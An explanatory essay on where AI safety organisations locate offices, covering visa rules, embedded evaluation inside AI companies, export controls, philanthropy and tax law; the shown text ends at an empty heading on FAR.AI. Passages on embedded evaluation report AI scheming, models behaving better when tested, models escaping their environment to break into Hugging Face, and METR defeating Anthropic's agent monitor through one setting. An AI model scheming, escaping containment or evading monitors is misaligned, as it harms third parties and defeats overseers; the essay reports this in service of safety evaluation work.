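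Governments decide who may work in their countries, so visa rules are political. An American group that opens a London office because its recruits cannot enter the United States is responding to American policy, even though the office's purpose is to hire people.

The $100,000 fee applied to hospitals, universities and technology companies, and was not designed to stop AI safety research, so it would be equally misleading to describe the group as fleeing persecution. An office opened because of the fee would still count as a response to political risk. But because the risk came from a general rule, the organisation would need a different kind of office than it would if a hostile government had singled it out.

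An office for people without American visas needs workspace and a local company that can employ them. Headquarters can own that company, pay its bills and keep all its records, because the only problem is that some staff cannot enter the country. An office meant to survive a political attack on headquarters would need its own board and donors. An American group that opens a wholly controlled British subsidiary soon after a visa restriction is therefore more likely to be solving a hiring problem than preparing for such an attack.

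The court blocked the H-1B fee in July 2026, a month before MATS began recruiting for its Residency, which offered London as one of the locations. By then the fee was no longer an obstacle to hiring in Berkeley, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the London posts. But MATS could have planned those posts months earlier, and a cautious employer would know that an appeals court might reinstate the fee.

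Policy can also affect where an organisation locates indirectly. McKenzie reports that the American Institute of Physics suggested that worries about science funding and changes in visa policy had driven a record number of foreign physicists with new doctorates to leave the United States in 2025. Some of them have skills that AI safety groups want. If a group later opened an office in Europe to hire them, its director could truthfully give the available talent as the reason, even though American policy had helped to send those people there.

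If officials began refusing visas because of what applicants work on, a general visa rule would no longer be distinct from a threat to a particular organisation. In December 2025 the State Department told consular officers to check whether H-1B applicants had worked in areas such as content moderation, fact-checking and online safety, and to treat people who had helped to censor Americans as ineligible. The Foundation for Freedom Online has already compared AI safety experts to the people who policed online speech, although testing whether an AI agent can work without supervision is a different job from removing social media posts. If consular officers adopted the Foundation's view, METR could be unable to bring its chosen recruits to Berkeley even if it kept its exemption from the H-1B cap. Opening a London office for those recruits would then be a response to a threat against the field,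 even if everyone there had been hired for ordinary research.

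## Closeness to AI companies and access to their models

Evaluators need models to test as well as staff, and only the AI companies can supply models they have not yet released. If companies gave nearby evaluators better access, an evaluator would have a reason to open an office in San Francisco whatever it thought of the American government. For most of the field's history, distance mattered little because companies let outsiders test models over the internet. That began to change in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI started bringing evaluators inside the companies.

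### Testing models from another country

Before a release, a company may give evaluators one or more checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside assessors and said assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI says it also gave outside testers secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5 to measure, among other things, the model's virology knowledge and how long it could work without help.

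Apollo showed how much an evaluator could learn this way. It specialises in scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. In 2025, about a year before Apollo announced an office in San Francisco, Anthropic let it test an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo recommended against deploying that version. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released model schemed half as often as the early one in tests where the instructions did not push it towards a goal. Apollo was later unsure whether its advice had been too cautious, but the London evaluator had evidently seen enough of the American company's model to give it.

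Remote testing has limits that better internet access would not remove. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before outsiders see the finished version. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

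Apollo's main example was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who received only the final version of a model would have been too late to prevent this.

### What evaluators gain by working inside a company

In embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by GovAI researchers, reports that METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting would make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made Anthropic much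 less likely to monitor it. METR said this flaw was very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Security is another reason to have evaluators work in a company's offices. A company that grants deep access over the internet has to issue login credentials. Attackers could steal these from a careless evaluator and use them to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or disable its safety controls. In its own offices, the company can provide the laptops, lock the room and control what leaves it. Charnock and colleagues consider deeper access to sensitive information the main benefit of embedding evaluators.

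But Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a company's own remote employees. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine technical safeguards that could make deep remote evaluations secure. A company that lets its engineers work from home on company laptops could lend one to a vetted evaluator in London. Whether evaluators must be on site therefore depends largely on what companies will permit.

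| Work | What evaluators need | Can they do it from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Access to a checkpoint | Yes, and Apollo has done so |
| Studying a model's internals | Weights or detailed data from inside the model | Yes, with strong security |
| Testing how a company monitors its own AI agents | The company's live systems | In theory, but METR's first test took place inside Anthropic |
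| Investigating an incident | Logs, transcripts and explanations from staff | Partly, but companies may keep the records on site |
| Learning what employees worry about | Interviews and informal conversation | Interviews by video, but few chance conversations |

Informal conversation is the hardest benefit of being nearby to replace. An engineer may mention a problem over lunch that nobody would put in an official document, and a visitor who hears about it can ask to see the system that afternoon. When the working day starts in San Francisco, it is 5 p.m. in London, so the same exchange could take until the next day.

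Working on site at an AI company does not guarantee good access, though. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not run the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

### OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators

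In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols.

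The terms fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that an evaluator from Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

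These restrictions remove some of the advantage of being on site. An evaluator who can talk only to approved people and cannot follow the staff's everyday discussions could do nearly as well by video call. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment. They still give evaluators more access than outsiders usually get. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks) and can set its own priorities within that run.

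The length of these arrangements matters more to an evaluator's choice of location than the rules about Slack. British citizens can visit the United States without a visa for at most 90 days, and only for limited business purposes. A London team might fly people in for a six-day investigation or even Transluce's six-week pilot. But Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded assessments become continuous. An evaluator that wants to do this longer work needs people who can live and work near the company.

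Closeness also puts evaluators' independence at risk. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement METR began with Anthropic in October raises questions about independent oversight. Evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do. However, much of the risk comes from the contract, which would apply equally to an evaluator based in London.

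Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control of its report, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask it to remove confidential information. OpenAI approves each member of the visiting team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems, so access depends on trust in particular people as well as in their organisation.

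### Apollo Research expands from London to San Francisco

Apollo announced its launch as a research organisation in London in May 2023. It wanted to become an outside auditor of the leading companies' models and to advise governments on rules for such audits. Apollo Research (2023) did not explain why it had chosen London. It soon became one of LISA's tenants. Apollo seems to have expected the companies to worry about giving outsiders access, since it was already working on ways to protect their intellectual property. Two months after the announcement, it published its security practices.

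Apollo had American as well as British ties from the start. It began as a project of Rethink Priorities, an American charity whose fiscal sponsorship gave it 501(c)(3) status.

In January 2026 Apollo announced it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast and that it would struggle to meet this demand as a nonprofit. It also wanted to sell products that monitor AI agents, starting with coding agents. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round. The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of both Apollo and its funders, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took that seat.

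The announcement does not name the state or country where the new company is incorporated, but it is almost certainly in the United States, because the public benefit corporation is an American legal form. Apollo also has a British company, Apollo Research AI Ltd, which the job site Hunt UK Visa Sponsors lists as able to sponsor work visas. The conversion probably moved Apollo from an American charity to an American business and left the British company to employ people in London.

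Becoming a business reduced one political risk for Apollo, since a company with no tax exemption cannot lose it and investors' money does not depend on whether donors can deduct their gifts. But Apollo probably did not convert for that reason. It said it expected philanthropy to go on paying for its governance work and some of its research, and that it had publicly discussed becoming a business since 2023, when Joe Biden was president. The date is good evidence that the later threats to American nonprofits did not prompt the plan.

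By May 2026, Apollo Research had three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten there by the end of the year. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gave no explicit reason for the office. It discussed the jobs available and said that Apollo could sponsor visas and arrange internal transfers.

Those transfers make London useful as a way into the United States. Because Apollo is a business, it has to enter the H-1B lottery, but the L-1 visa, which has no lottery or quota, lets a company move an employee from a foreign office to an American one. The employee must normally have worked abroad for the company for at least a year, as a manager or as someone with specialised knowledge of its work. Apollo could therefore hire a researcher in London now and move them to San Francisco later, which neither METR nor a start-up whose only office is in California could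 do.

In the same update, Apollo announced that it would open a Washington office in June, and this time it gave a reason, citing "significantly increased US government interest" in its work. The office would brief officials on scheming and the risks of AI that companies use internally, particularly as they affect national security and government purchasing. At the end of September, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified before the US Senate.

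Apollo may have chosen San Francisco for its office for several reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the city, as are many potential buyers of Apollo's monitoring software. Apollo has argued that outside evaluators are most useful when they build up expertise in scheming and apply it at several companies, and one office there is close to two of them. The city also has a large supply of engineers.

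Apollo Research's job advertisements favour the hiring explanation. In a later, undated post, it said that all the advertised roles were open in both London and San Francisco. If Apollo mainly wanted to be close to the companies, it would probably have reserved its evaluation jobs for San Francisco and kept its other engineers in London, where offices are cheaper. Letting candidates choose means it can recruit people who would refuse to live in one of the two cities.

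Embedded evaluation probably did not prompt Apollo's office, since Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei made their public commitments four months after Apollo announced the office. Apollo could have anticipated the trend from METR's work at Anthropic in March, though. Either way, the office became more valuable in November, when OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo staff work inside the company for four months. Apollo had 19 technical staff in the 2025 count, so six is probably a large share of its researchers even after a year of growth.

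Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will "work within OpenAI" but does not say in which city. The latest public figure for Apollo's San Francisco office is three people, in May. If the six team members are working at OpenAI's headquarters, either the office has at least doubled its staff since then or some of them have come from London.

Apollo was the only one of OpenAI's four partners that had started outside the United States. But when it became a partner, it already had an American office, American investors and, very probably, an American parent company. Its inclusion is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would embed an evaluator with no American presence.

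Fear of the American government explains very little of Apollo's choice of locations. In the first half of 2026, Apollo added two American offices and took on American investors while officials were taking action against other nonprofits. There is also no sign that it was escaping Britain, since it kept hiring in London. Apollo would very likely have opened in San Francisco under a friendlier president too.

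### The British government's office in San Francisco

Britain's AI Security Institute had made a similar choice two years earlier, in 2024, when it announced that it would open an office in San Francisco. *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons: to hire more top talent, to work closely with the US AI Safety Institute and to have more contact with other AI researchers.

This comparison is useful because a British government body had no reason to hedge against the British government. It could already test models from London and had more money and official influence than any nonprofit evaluator, but it still wanted people in San Francisco. Hiring and contact with researchers were evidently enough to justify an office there without any political motive, so Apollo's similar decision needs no political explanation.

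It is unclear what became of the British institute's San Francisco office. The American institute soon came under an administration with different priorities, and by 2025 it had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which weakened one of the three reasons for the office. A thriving San Francisco office might have let Geoffrey Irving keep his job at the British institute when he moved back to the Bay Area in 2026, but he may have wanted to start something new anyway.

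### AI companies expand in London

While Apollo was opening in San Francisco, the companies it tests were growing in London. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic had taken space for 800 people around King's Cross, about four times its London staff at the time. OpenAI had opened its first permanent British office, and Google was moving teams into a new 11-storey building nearby. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, more than two and a half times the total for all of 2025.

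An executive at the developer British Land said, "It's all about talent." He has an interest in the boom because the company has offices to let, but LISA's founders made much the same point in 2023 about researchers who would not leave London.

An evaluator that wants to be close to AI companies could therefore stay in London, where GovAI is already near Anthropic and Google. This should help with hiring, meetings and informal contact, but it would help with embedded evaluation only if the right teams were there. To judge whether a company monitors its AI agents properly, an evaluator needs access to the people who run the monitoring, and they may not work there, even if the office has 800 employees.

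Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If it invited evaluators to work inside the company, a London organisation would have the same advantage that METR has in Berkeley. But the embedded assessments of 2026 described here were all at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The growth of large American AI companies in London could help keep evaluators there, but it also makes hiring harder for evaluators, which could slow their growth. Constantin reports that these companies are bidding up pay for the people British start-ups want to hire. Apollo and the AI Security Institute recruit some of the same engineers.

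### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or provide them to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Having a London office next door to Anthropic would not have helped an evaluator get access without that licence. The law firm called the restrictions an unprecedented use of export controls.

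Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own noncitizen employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a kind of export, even within the country. Anthropic decided that the only way to comply was to switch off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

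The government's concern seems to have been cybersecurity. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says it involved a possible way round the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's response to the concerns and accused it of "recklessness". Neither account mentions outside evaluators as a reason for the order.

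The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Mayer Brown reports that the government had already authorised release to some trusted partners. The order had lasted 18 days. In that time an evaluator could lose its chance to test a model before release, but it would be unlikely to move its staff.

Whom the order covered mattered more to evaluators than how long it lasted. Overseas offices are exposed to such an order, as is a San Francisco office with many staff on work visas.

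| Tester | Position under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| American citizen in Berkeley | Not covered |
| American citizen in London | Unclear, because the order also restricted exports |
| British citizen in Berkeley on a work visa | Covered |
| British citizen in London | Covered |

It is also unclear how the order applies to permanent residents. Export rules usually treat them like citizens, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. The distinctions made no difference to ordinary customers because Anthropic cut off everyone. They would matter in a longer dispute in which a company had time to check its users and readmit the Americans.

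Apollo could therefore not protect itself by transferring British researchers to San Francisco, because they would still be foreign nationals. It would have to hire Americans. METR does all its work in Berkeley, but it would also be affected if it relied on recruits with H-1B visas to test a restricted model. The AI Security Institute would be in a worse position than either, since it is a foreign government body with a mostly British staff. However, an allied government could ask the US government for a licence more easily than a private group could.

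The order could push evaluators towards the United States, whose government issued it, because a foreign evaluator that feared another such order would gain by hiring American citizens and keeping them in the country. To outsiders, this would look like an ordinary expansion to be near the companies. Apollo's San Francisco office opened at least a month before the order, so it cannot be an example. Later growth there could be partly a precaution, but Apollo has not described it that way.

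The order also makes a London office less useful as a hedge against the American government. A hedge is much weaker if the office depends on American money and models, as the earlier calculation showed. An administration hostile enough to disable an evaluator's headquarters could also stop American companies from giving the London office access to new models. The London staff could then test only models whose weights anyone can download, or older ones the government had not restricted.

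According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If so, the government would find it hard to keep such controls on the whole industry for long. It could more easily target one company, or let ordinary customers use a model while restricting the deeper access that evaluators need.

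An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

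Early access for the US government does not give private evaluators access. It may even delay access for foreign evaluators, if a company prefers to wait for the government's reaction before sharing a checkpoint with them. But in November, OpenAI chose Apollo for one of its four pilots, five months after the government had shown that it could cut foreigners off from a model overnight.

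## Funders, tax law and legal form

Money crosses borders more easily than access to an unreleased AI model does, and many American grants pay for researchers in London. But an American foundation needs much less paperwork to fund an American charity than to fund a British company. A group's funding source can therefore affect where it incorporates, even if its staff never move.

### Where the money comes from

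Coefficient Giving, in San Francisco, gives far more to AI safety than any other funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grants platform, puts Coefficient's 2025 grants at $409 million, about 72 percent of the total for the eight funders with 2025 figures. The share is approximate because some money appears twice and the $409 million includes a general fund for catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field alone, up from $168 million in 2024. Using that figure would lower Coefficient's share only to 69 percent.

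| Funder | Based in | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | San Francisco | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Britain | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30 million | Up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Britain and Sweden | No figure | $100 million |
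| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | United States | $35 million | $64 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Berlin | No figure | About $10 million |

Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, so its location is weak evidence of where the money comes from. Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR are the clearest European sources. Together they might provide 11 percent of the 2026 total for the bulletin's 13 funders, but probably less, because Macroscopic's figure also covers causes such as animal welfare. Coefficient's share would fall to about 54 percent if every forecast came true.

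Even these shares understate how few people the money comes from. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's funds. In 2026 Moskovitz also funded $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round, alongside SFF's original donor, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with a shared office in Berkeley, has several funders, but some of their money comes from the same sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) calls the backers of its 2025 commitments diverse and names five: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Center began with a large grant from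 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient.

FAR.AI did not publish each funder's share of the $30 million. Having five funders should protect it if one loses interest, but would protect it less against action by the American government, because all five operate mainly from the United States.

### Sending $1 million to a British group

Suppose an American private foundation, a charity usually funded by one donor or family, wants to give $1 million over two years to a British safety group. The group is a company limited by guarantee, like GovAI's British subsidiary. That legal form does not by itself make it a charity.

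The foundation wants the grant to count towards the amount it must give away each year. It also has to avoid making a "taxable expenditure". If it sent the $1 million without any of the required checks, it would owe a tax of 20 percent, or $200,000, and a further 100 percent if it didn't correct the mistake.

The British group could apply to the IRS for recognition as a public charity, a 501(c)(3) that usually has many sources of support. If the IRS granted it, the foundation would only have to confirm that status and keep proof of payment. Few small foreign groups have this recognition, so the foundation would more often use one of two other procedures.

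The first is an equivalency determination, in which the foundation establishes that the group would qualify as a public charity if it were American. The foundation normally relies on written advice from a lawyer, accountant or other adviser who can practise before the IRS. According to the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2017), the adviser should check that the group's rules commit it to charitable purposes and require any remaining assets to go to another charity or a government if it closes. The group may do only a little lobbying and may not support election candidates. The advice stays valid for up to two years.

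The adviser must also check who funds the group, which could be a problem in a field with one dominant donor. A group more than five years old usually has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. A private foundation's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the group's total support. Suppose the British group received $5 million over five years, $4 million of it from one American foundation and $1 million from the British government. The government money counts in full, but only $100,000 of the foundation's does, so public support is $1.1 million, or 22 percent. The group would have to qualify under a looser test that considers other evidence of broad support. A younger group only needs a reasonable prospect of passing.

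If the group passes, the foundation can give the $1 million as general support. The group does not need a separate bank account for the money, and the foundation does not have to collect annual reports, according to the Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility*.

Under expenditure responsibility, the foundation has to supervise the grant but does not have to show that the group resembles an American charity. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the procedure. The foundation first looks into the group's history and managers. One of the group's directors then signs an agreement to spend the money only on the stated purpose, open the accounts for inspection and repay anything misspent. The foundation might then pay $500,000. At the end of its financial year, the group reports how it used the money, and the foundation reports the grant to the IRS and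 pays the second $500,000. If someone diverts part of the grant, the foundation can avoid the tax by trying to recover the money and withholding further payments.

The agreement also forbids the group from using the grant to influence legislation. This would hardly affect an evaluator that tests models. A policy institute could spend the $1 million on research into AI law, but it would need other money to lobby for a bill.

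Foundations may choose either procedure. The Council on Foundations suggests an equivalency determination for a long relationship and expenditure responsibility for a single grant. CAF America, a charity that passes American donations to organisations abroad, generally uses expenditure responsibility and notes that some charities cannot meet the requirements of an equivalency determination.

A fiscal sponsor lets the foundation avoid both. The foundation pays the $1 million to the sponsor, which takes a fee, assumed here to be 7 percent, and spends the remaining $930,000 on the London project. But the sponsor must have real control over the money. If the foundation earmarks the grant for the British company and leaves the sponsor no choice, tax law treats it as a foreign grant. The project therefore has to accept the sponsor's authority, as GovAI did until 2024.

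A group with an American parent charity, as GovAI now has, doesn't need a sponsor or have to pay its fee. The foundation pays the parent, which funds its British subsidiary and keeps records showing that the money served charitable purposes. The group must maintain two companies in two countries, and the parent must pass the public support test to remain a public charity, so relying on one donor is still a problem. The main benefit is that each new foundation doesn't have to investigate a foreign group.

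| Route for the $1 million | Main constraint on the British group | Effect of a US ban on foundations' foreign grants |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalency determination | Must resemble an American public charity | Money stops |
| Expenditure responsibility | Annual reports and no lobbying with the grant | Money stops |
| Fiscal sponsor | Sponsor's fee and control | Money continues unless the ban covers public charities too |
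| American parent | Parent's control and the cost of two companies | Money continues unless the ban covers public charities too |

A US parent is usually worth the trouble for a group that expects several American grants. It also gives some protection against a narrowly written ban, but it puts the whole group at risk if the parent loses its tax exemption.

A foundation that gives a business money for charitable work must exercise expenditure responsibility, even if the business is American. This is the same paperwork that foreign grants can require. Apollo's conversion to a public benefit corporation opened it to investors but probably made foundation grants harder to arrange.

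### Tax relief for individual donors

Individual Americans can generally deduct gifts to American charities but not gifts made directly to foreign ones. Since the start of 2026, donors who itemise deductions have been able to deduct only what they give above 0.5 percent of their income. If a donor with an income of $400,000 gives $10,000 to an American safety charity, the first $2,000 is not deductible. At a tax rate of 35 percent, deducting the other $8,000 saves the donor $2,800. The same gift made directly to a British charity would normally save nothing.

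The difference can be much greater for employees of AI companies whose shares have risen in value. Employees who have held their shares for more than a year can usually give them to an American public charity, deduct the full market value and pay no tax on the gain.

In Britain the main tax relief on donations is Gift Aid. If a taxpayer gives £8,000 to a British charity, the charity claims another £2,000 from the government. A donor who pays tax at 40 percent can also claim back £2,000, so the charity receives £10,000 and the donor pays £6,000. A direct gift to METR in Berkeley would not qualify, and neither would a gift to a London company that the British tax authority does not recognise as a charity. A British legal seat is therefore not enough to attract donors who want the relief.

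Donors can often get around these limits. An American can give to CAF America, which makes its own grant to a British group. Some charities qualify in both countries, which helps Americans who work in London and file tax returns with both governments. A safety group can use an intermediary for occasional gifts from abroad, but it has more reason to set up its own charity in the donors' country if it expects large gifts every year.

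### Do organisations move to be near funders?

In a forum debate about where effective altruists should gather, one participant joked that "funders' effects" had made the Bay Area a hub, because GiveWell and MIRI moved there to be closer to their funders. A LessWrong page also gives donors as one reason for MIRI's move. Both accounts are second-hand.

GiveWell had a good reason to be near Good Ventures, the foundation with which it was developing a grantmaking programme, and the dates fit that explanation quite well. Moskovitz and Tuna started Good Ventures in 2011, and GiveWell finished moving to San Francisco in 2013. The partnership between the two organisations later grew into Coefficient.

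MIRI's case is less clear. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor when its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, which began in 2010. By then MIRI had been in the Bay Area for about five years. It may have moved there to find donors, but it may also have won some of them because it was already there.

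American funders have not generally required groups to set up in the United States. Apollo received $1,535,480 in start-up funding in June 2023, a month after it announced its launch in London, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*. A further grant of $2,178,700 came later. Apollo was new and needed money, so Open Philanthropy could have asked it to set up in California, but the published description mentions no such condition. Apollo's fiscal sponsor, an American charity, could handle the money while the researchers stayed in London, so Open Philanthropy probably did not need to make a foreign grant.

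BlueDot Impact, a training organisation formerly run from London, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. It had not needed to move to win Coefficient's support, because Coefficient had already awarded it $25.6 million in 2025. The two organisations became closer after the move, and in September 2026 Coefficient handed BlueDot its programme of grants for people changing careers. BlueDot is also building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people, which suggests that it wanted to be near researchers and founders as well. Manifund does not give a reason for the move.

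Resolution had already announced its main office in Berkeley when its $160 million grant became public in July 2026. The grant was Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety and exceeded the top of Resolution's initial fundraising target, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution's founders had argued in their launch statement that one large organisation would be easier to fund than several small ones. Funding therefore influenced Resolution's size, but the founders did not give it as a reason for choosing Berkeley.

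A few smaller funders do consider location. In its 2026 call for AI projects, the Foresight Institute strongly preferred applicants who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Grants were typically $30,000 to $100,000. A $5 million fund from the AI training company Mercor accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain.

Personal contact probably matters more than formal conditions. Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grantees through their own research and contacts. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Founders who know a grantmaker have an advantage, and it is easier to meet Coefficient's staff in San Francisco than in London. This could draw new groups to the Bay Area even if no funder asks them to go.

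### London offices that depend on American money

As the earlier calculation showed, a London office is a weak hedge if it depends on American money. Its reserves determine how long it could survive without that money. Suppose the office spends $3 million a year, gets 80 percent of that from American foundations and has $1.5 million in reserve. If the US government stopped the grants, the office would lose $200,000 a month and run out of money in seven and a half months. It would need $3.6 million in reserve to have 18 months to find new donors.

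A foundation could provide those reserves by paying several years' support in advance. An equivalency determination suits this better than expenditure responsibility because the grant can be for general support. Paying in instalments protects the foundation if the group misuses the money, but a ban would stop any remaining instalments.

The ordinary rules still worked in the summer of 2025. That August, the IRS released a decision accepting a foundation's planned grants to two foreign charities under expenditure responsibility, which Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 202531009* (2025) summarises. One routine ruling is weak evidence of how a hostile administration would treat grants to AI safety groups, and a president could use sanctions without changing the tax rules.

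European funders could keep some offices open. GTR, which has supported Apollo, received a boost in September 2026 when its founder, Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years. But an office costing $3 million would use almost a third of GTR's expected yearly grants. Astralis has more to give and says no single donor dominates its funds. Foreign money carries political risk for American groups too. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, for example, stopped funding them in 2025.

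None of the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin gives protection from the American government as a reason to pay for work abroad. Astralis funds AI safety work in Europe and Asia because it considers that work neglected. The bulletin is a short guide for applicants and donors, so some funders may have paid for such protection without announcing it.

One funder, Founders Pledge, has openly spent money to counter political risk in Britain. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports its $100,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, for polling and media work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge believed political support for these institutions had weakened and a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. If the AI Security Institute closed, London would have less to offer an American evaluator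 that wanted a second base.

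## Offices opened to be near governments

Governments can attract safety organisations as well as threaten them. Some governments pay for tests of AI models, and organisations hope to persuade others. A government can buy tests from a group on another continent, but persuading officials usually takes repeated meetings. If closeness to government matters, it should therefore draw policy institutes to capital cities more strongly than it draws evaluators.

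### New offices in Washington

On 13 November 2026 GovAI announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington during the previous year. Its US policy research team had five people, and GovAI hoped to expand it to dozens "in the coming years". GovAI's website listed about 60 people that month, so the team was about 8 percent of the organisation. If the team grew to 30 and the rest of GovAI stayed the same size, it would be about 35 percent.

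GovAI expected the next few years to be critical for American AI policy, and saw a fast-growing need in Washington for expert advice and trained people. It did not need an office there to comment on policy, since it had been sending comments to federal agencies since 2022 or earlier without permanent staff in the city, but training is harder to provide from London. After its first 13 fellows in autumn 2025, GovAI brought 17 more to Washington in summer 2026 for three months of full-time work. It also runs a part-time course for people already working in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three groups had completed the course by November, and few of them could have attended it in Britain.

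GovAI had an unusual reason to stay away, because Senator Cruz had asked the Justice Department to investigate it as a possible foreign agent. It opened the office anyway, and announced its plans two months after Trump and Pentagon officials attacked people who worry about AI. Hiring dozens of researchers makes more sense as an attempt to influence policy than as an answer to Cruz's complaint about a "virtual" office, since a small real office would have been enough to answer that.

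The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, made a similar move on 2 June 2026 when it set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress buy, govern and use advanced AI. In the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), executive director Dan Hendrycks called advanced AI "a national security technology" and said officials needed partners who understood both AI and national security. Apollo gave a similar reason for its Washington office, which it planned to open that month.

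CAIS named four senior people at the institute but did not publish the institute's budget or total staff. The director, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy, then advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had been acting Commerce Secretary. People with these careers mostly live in or near Washington, so being there helped the institute hire as well as reach officials.

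Expanding in Washington made both groups easier for the US government to consult. It did not bring them under a new government, because both were already legally based in the United States.

### FAR.AI opens in Singapore

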